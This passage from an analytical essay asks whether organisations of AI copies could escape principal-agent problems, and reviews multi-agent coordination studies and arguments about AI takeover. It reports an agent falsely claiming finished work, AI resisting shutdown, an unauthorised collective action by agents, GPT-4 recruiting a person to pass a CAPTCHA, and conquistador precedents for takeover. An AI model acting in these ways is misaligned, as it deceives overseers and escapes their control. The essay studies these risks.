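The model assumes that the managers cannot coordinate without headquarters, but direct coordination helped Murray and Haviland reach Montreal within a day of each other in 1760. If two café managers could agree to share supplies and staff, they would get some of the benefits of coordination without giving up control, and headquarters would have less to offer.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, and that AI can also move this knowledge outward. A single restaurant owner could use AI to forecast as well as a large company does, and would no longer need to belong to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen but think central control will still prevail where activities depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's outcome also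 requires AI to be widely available, which is the opposite of one AI directing everything.

It is unclear how much local knowledge AI can codify. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour, but also work in which undocumented business rules still held back AI coding systems. Wars produce many rare situations with little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI does worse in such situations, though they expect this weakness to shrink.

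Some knowledge may also be too short-lived to collect. The AI company Thinking Machines, in a statement reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2026), called productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and said that central planning does not fail for lack of intelligence. With a 0.2-second delay, even fleeting knowledge can reach the centre in time if a sensor or a person records it, which answers part of this objection.

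The centre still has to know what to ask for. In *Context Engineering*, a blog post replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, cpwalker argues that AI can process anything but that the hard part is deciding what it needs to know. London had this kind of problem when Frere controlled what it heard about the Zulus. A central AI with its own cameras and sensors would depend less on any one agent's account, but it would be as badly informed as Hicks Beach wherever its only source was an agent with a reason to mislead it.

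The model's case for local ownership also depends on managers working harder when they keep more of the profit. An AI's agents might not need that incentive if they already shared its aims.

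## Would copies of one AI escape the principal-agent problem?

Large companies can buy in bulk and spread their costs, but they don't keep growing until a few run everything, partly because a bigger company has more employees with aims of their own, whom it must pay, watch and check. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that a company would avoid this problem if it were staffed by copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

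Dai assumes that copies of one AI would have the same values, or at least much closer values than different people have, so they would have no reason to deceive one another. A copy in charge could trust the information the others gave it and would not need bonuses or inspectors to keep them working. Dai also thinks that differences in values cause most of the costs that limit human organisations. If so, an organisation of copies could keep growing until, in the extreme case, one AI controlled the whole economy.

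He uses a monopoly to show how differing values can prevent a worthwhile trade. Suppose, with invented prices, that a monopolist can make a product for £2 and has two customers. One would pay up to £10 and the other up to £5, but neither will admit it, so the monopolist has to set a single price. It earns £8 by selling one at £10, but only £6 by selling two at £5. So it charges £10, and the second customer goes without something worth £3 more to him than it costs to make. If the seller and the customers were copies of one AI, the second customer would truthfully say that £5 was his limit, and they would trade.

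### Do copies want the same things?

Two copies can have identically worded goals and still be rivals. Francis I of France supposedly said that he and Charles V agreed perfectly, since they both wanted Milan. If an AI's goal is to cure a disease, it doesn't matter which copy finds the cure, but if its goal is to keep itself running, two copies will compete for the last free computer. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that some researchers think AI agents might come to resist being shut down even if nobody designs them to. Dai's first premise therefore depends on the AI's goal, even when the agents are exact copies.

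Copies may also become different from each other. After a year, a copy running a port would have different memories from one running a hospital, and further training could change their values as well as their skills. Dai thinks copies could specialise and probably still share the values of the whole. He contrasts them with digital emulations of human brains, which the researcher Carl Shulman had considered in an earlier paper. An organisation of emulations would have to either use the best person for each job, which brings in different values, or use copies of one person for everything.

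The earlier delegation model, in which the best action drifts with a variance of 100 a month, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a copy's aims also drift at random, but with a variance of only 1 a month. The copy then remains a better judge than the centre for 100 times the round-trip communication time between them, which is about 33 years if the round trip takes four months by letter and 20 seconds if it takes 0.2 seconds. This assumes that the centre sees everything the copy sees, only later, and has time to decide.

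Once a copy had drifted that far, the centre could take back its decisions or overwrite it with a fresh copy, which Philip II could not do to a governor. Overwriting it would erase anything it had learned but not yet reported.

### Can a copy trust its orders?

Even if all the copies share the same aims, each has to know that a message comes from another copy. A digital signature can show that the sender holds the right key, but not that the sender's values are free of tampering. In 1777 Washington saw through Howe's false letter to Burgoyne at once, but he had only one letter to judge. An enemy who captured one copy of an AI could test thousands of false orders on it in private, then send the one that worked to all the others.

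A copy guarding against this has to check its orders, which brings back some of the overhead Dai hoped to remove. It might refuse a surprising order until it had confirmation, much as a viceroy suspended a decree he thought the king had signed on false information.

A loyal copy can misread a sensor or think it has finished a job when it hasn't, so its honest reports can be wrong and someone still has to check its work.

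### Costs that have nothing to do with values

In the discussion under Dai's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Dai's premise about costs. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, not that he was at odds with its aims. Explaining the whole plan to everybody might have cost too much even if they had all shared the same aims.

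Dai replied that a company of loyal copies would not have to explain the whole plan. It could run each division almost as a separate company, as the economist Robin Hanson had described, and the chief executive would step in only when two divisions could gain by coordinating. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also written that even people with identical values might coordinate poorly.

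The Armada illustrates Hanson's point. Medina Sidonia and Parma both wanted to land the army in England, and they still failed to meet. Clinton and Cornwallis had the additional problem of wanting different campaigns. Shared values would have helped the British in Virginia much more than the Spanish off Calais.

### Two copies writing one program

Experiments with today's AI systems can test whether copies coordinate well when they have little reason for conflict. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of coding agents based on the same language model. In each of 652 tasks, the two agents had to add different features to the same software. They worked in separate workspaces but could message each other at any time, and the recipient saw each message before its next step. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both features.

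Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that had to add both features itself.

Delay cannot explain this, because messages arrived almost instantly. When the researchers switched messaging off, the success rate did not change significantly. The agents used messages to avoid editing the same lines, but they often failed to agree on what those lines should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use.

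Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if it had not. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at a particular place and later reported the job done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have known, because the agents had no access to each other's workspaces. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication broke down, for example when an agent never answered a direct question.

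The agents in the experiment seem to have failed through lack of attention and skill. Each agent had its own feature to look after, so their aims differed slightly, but a conflict of aims would not explain why an agent left out its own work.

Larger groups did worse. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time, three agents 46.5 per cent and four agents 30 per cent. The decline was steeper than it would have been if each extra agent had only added another feature that could go wrong. If each agent's part had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs' results, four agents would have succeeded about 47 per cent of the time.

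### When does a leader help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, and gave the teams and the single agents equal computing budgets. In a centralised team, one agent assigned work to the others and checked it. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and a program simply joined their answers.

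Centralised teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, because several agents could search different sources at once. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A centralised team split this into research, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed an agent.

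Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs that coordination failures multiplied errors and wasted work by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones, where the leader caught some mistakes. These figures overstate the effect on results, since teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the speed and errors of teams of one to five copies of the same model on a programming job with twenty parts. In some teams the researchers assigned the parts in advance, and in others the agents chose for themselves. With assigned parts, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams that chose their own parts were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. They also had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for the assigned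 teams, because agents overwrote each other's files or started on parts that depended on unfinished ones.

Even perfect copies could speed up a job only so much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If a share *p* of the work can go on in parallel and *n* agents do it, the job can go at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast as with one agent.

| Share of the work that can go on in parallel | Limit with 5 agents | Limit with 100 agents | Limit with any number |
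|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.19 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |

Shared values do not change these figures. But the delays limit a single project more than a whole economy, because a bakery in Lyon and a mine in Chile rarely have to wait for each other.

A leader also reduces the number of communication channels. A hundred agents who all talk to one another form 4,950 pairs to coordinate, but only 99 if one of them leads and the rest talk only to the leader. However, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with fixed assignments lost more time waiting for their slowest member. Their comparison also makes central control look better than it is, because the researchers already knew which parts of the work depended on which. A real central command would have to find this out, and Philip II failed to find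 out about the shallows off Dunkirk.

A mixture of central and local control might work better than either alone. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen levels of delegation with five agents that all ran on one model. In five of six settings, some intermediate level had a higher average score than both full central control and full delegation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because thirteen of the fifteen levels were intermediate. If delegation made no difference, an intermediate level would still come top by chance in about five settings out of six. The best level also varied from one kind of task to another.

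### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than different models, but may also make the same mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents debate questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. They analysed 3,211 debates that ran for more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. In these debates, teams built from one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to recover from an error. The researchers suggest that agents using the same model leave each other's false assumptions unchallenged.

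Suppose each of five agents has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistake, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the four extra agents add nothing. Real copies probably fall between these two cases.

Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91 per cent of 500 successful debates. In the debates they compared, groups stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60 per cent of the failures and 8 per cent of the successes. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, partly because larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority.

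An AI made of copies would avoid rivalries like those between Spain's viceroys and judges, but the copies might all fail to notice when the centre was wrong.

### Will newer models do better?

AI companies have released much stronger models since these experiments. The debates used fairly small models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so their failure rates are probably a poor guide to those of the best systems. The coding pairs' success rates are likely to rise too, because an agent that forgets what its partner has just told it lacks a skill that training can improve. In successful runs, some pairs already divided the work clearly and confirmed the division with each other.

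Newer AI agents can evidently act together on a large scale at times. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that several hundred had joined a collective action that nobody had authorised.

Other results should last longer. Amdahl's law holds however capable the agents are. Kim and colleagues report that the relative merits of the team structures stayed consistent on newer models they had not used to build their analysis. They also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more of today's tasks, so companies will have less reason to use teams for them, though they may use teams on harder ones.

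This shows that shared values and instant messages are not enough for good coordination in current systems. It does not refute Dai, who was writing about future AI as capable as people.

### Loyal to whom?

Dai's argument concerns whether copies of an AI would be loyal to one another, not whether they would be loyal to the people who use them. Loyalty among the copies could make loyalty to users harder to achieve. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" could more easily pursue secret long-term goals, because none of its parts would take a bribe or inform on the others.

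Hanson thinks people exaggerate the danger from AI agents. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who feared that people would gradually lose control to AI systems whose real aims differed from theirs. Economists measure such losses as agency rents, the extra gains an agent can keep because his employer can't fully observe him. Hanson argued that economists have not found that smarter agents cause bigger losses, even though most of their models assume perfectly rational agents. He thought it far from obvious, for example, that a twelve-year-old king would do worse with cleverer advisers.

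Christiano replied that if neighbouring kingdoms also got cleverer advisers, competition between the kingdoms would become too complicated for the king to follow, and he would have to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers.

Two other researchers later searched the economic literature to see whether it supported Hanson. They found that the models usually assume the employer is as rational as the agent and knows everything the agent might do. They found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. The models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, which might not be true for a very powerful AI. If the danger is that an AI will do something harmful that nobody foresaw, a model that assumes perfect foresight can't show that the danger is small. This objection seems right, and it weakens Hanson's argument, but it doesn't prove that the losses would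 be large.

Kolt considers whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents. A bonus doesn't motivate a system that has no use for money. A company could build an AI that wanted money, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are supposed to solve. In many cases the agent also fails because it lacks competence rather than motivation, and a reward wouldn't help.

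Monitoring is difficult because AI agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but Kolt warns that these could fail in the same ways. Punishment also has little force against an agent that fears neither prison nor disgrace. Even with viceroys, who did fear prison, the Spanish crown's judicial review at the end of their terms worked badly. The people in charge can shut an AI agent down, unless too much depends on it or it resists.

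### When an AI hires people

An AI that lacked enough machines might have to work through people. This has already happened on a very small scale. Kolt cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He also cites a warning that an AI with permission to send emails could persuade someone to do something the AI was forbidden to do.

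Hired people have their own aims, so the AI would face the principal-agent problem in the king's position. Its workers could lie about what they had done, sell its plans or go to the police. Pay and threats would work on them. The AI could also supervise them far more closely than Philip II could supervise Alba, by reading every report as soon as it arrived, or by giving two strangers the same job and comparing their answers.

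Secrecy would limit how much discretion the AI could give its human workers. Burgoyne and Howe knew what the war was for and still misjudged what London wanted. A worker who doesn't know the real purpose of a task would find it even harder to judge what to do when something unexpected happens. He would have to either guess or stop and ask, which would add to the centre's workload. The AI could explain its purpose to people who sympathised with it, but then it would have to trust them to keep it secret.

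Kolt explains that an agent in common-law countries may normally hire a subagent only if he reasonably believes his principal consents. The exception is an emergency in which he can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. It is unclear how this rule would apply to an AI that hires people, and an AI with criminal aims would ignore it.

### Conquerors that nobody directed

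An AI might not need tight control of its agents to be dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued this from history in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The three men conquered large territories with small forces and only a moderate advantage in technology, even though they knew little about the places they attacked and their own side was divided. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might take over without being vastly more capable than everyone else.

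Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, against the wishes of the governor of Cuba. The governor sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and recruited its men. The Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Charles V made Cortés governor more than a year later. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, when a letter from Lisbon took about six months to reach him by sea.

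These men had far more discretion than Cornwallis had in Virginia. Slow mail hardly hindered them, because a king could not have planned the capture of an emperor he had barely heard of.

But the comparison has several weaknesses. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, who did much of the fighting for reasons of their own, and smallpox killed a large part of his enemies. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Afonso had no comparable help from disease, but he captured ports and did not try to conquer India. The three are also famous because they won. Narváez led another expedition to Florida in 1528 with about 300 men on land, and only four survivors reached Mexico.

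The conquerors weren't fully independent of the centre either. They needed ships, horses and recruits from Spain and Portugal or their colonies, and they wanted royal titles to what they had taken. But the crown didn't get obedient servants. The losers of the civil war over Cuzco murdered Pizarro in 1541, a few years before his brother Gonzalo's revolt.

An AI that wanted lasting control would have to prevent such quarrels, and copies with shared aims might help it do so. But its opponents could not count on quarrels among its agents to save them. Cortés and Narváez fought each other during the conquest of Mexico, and the Aztecs still lost.
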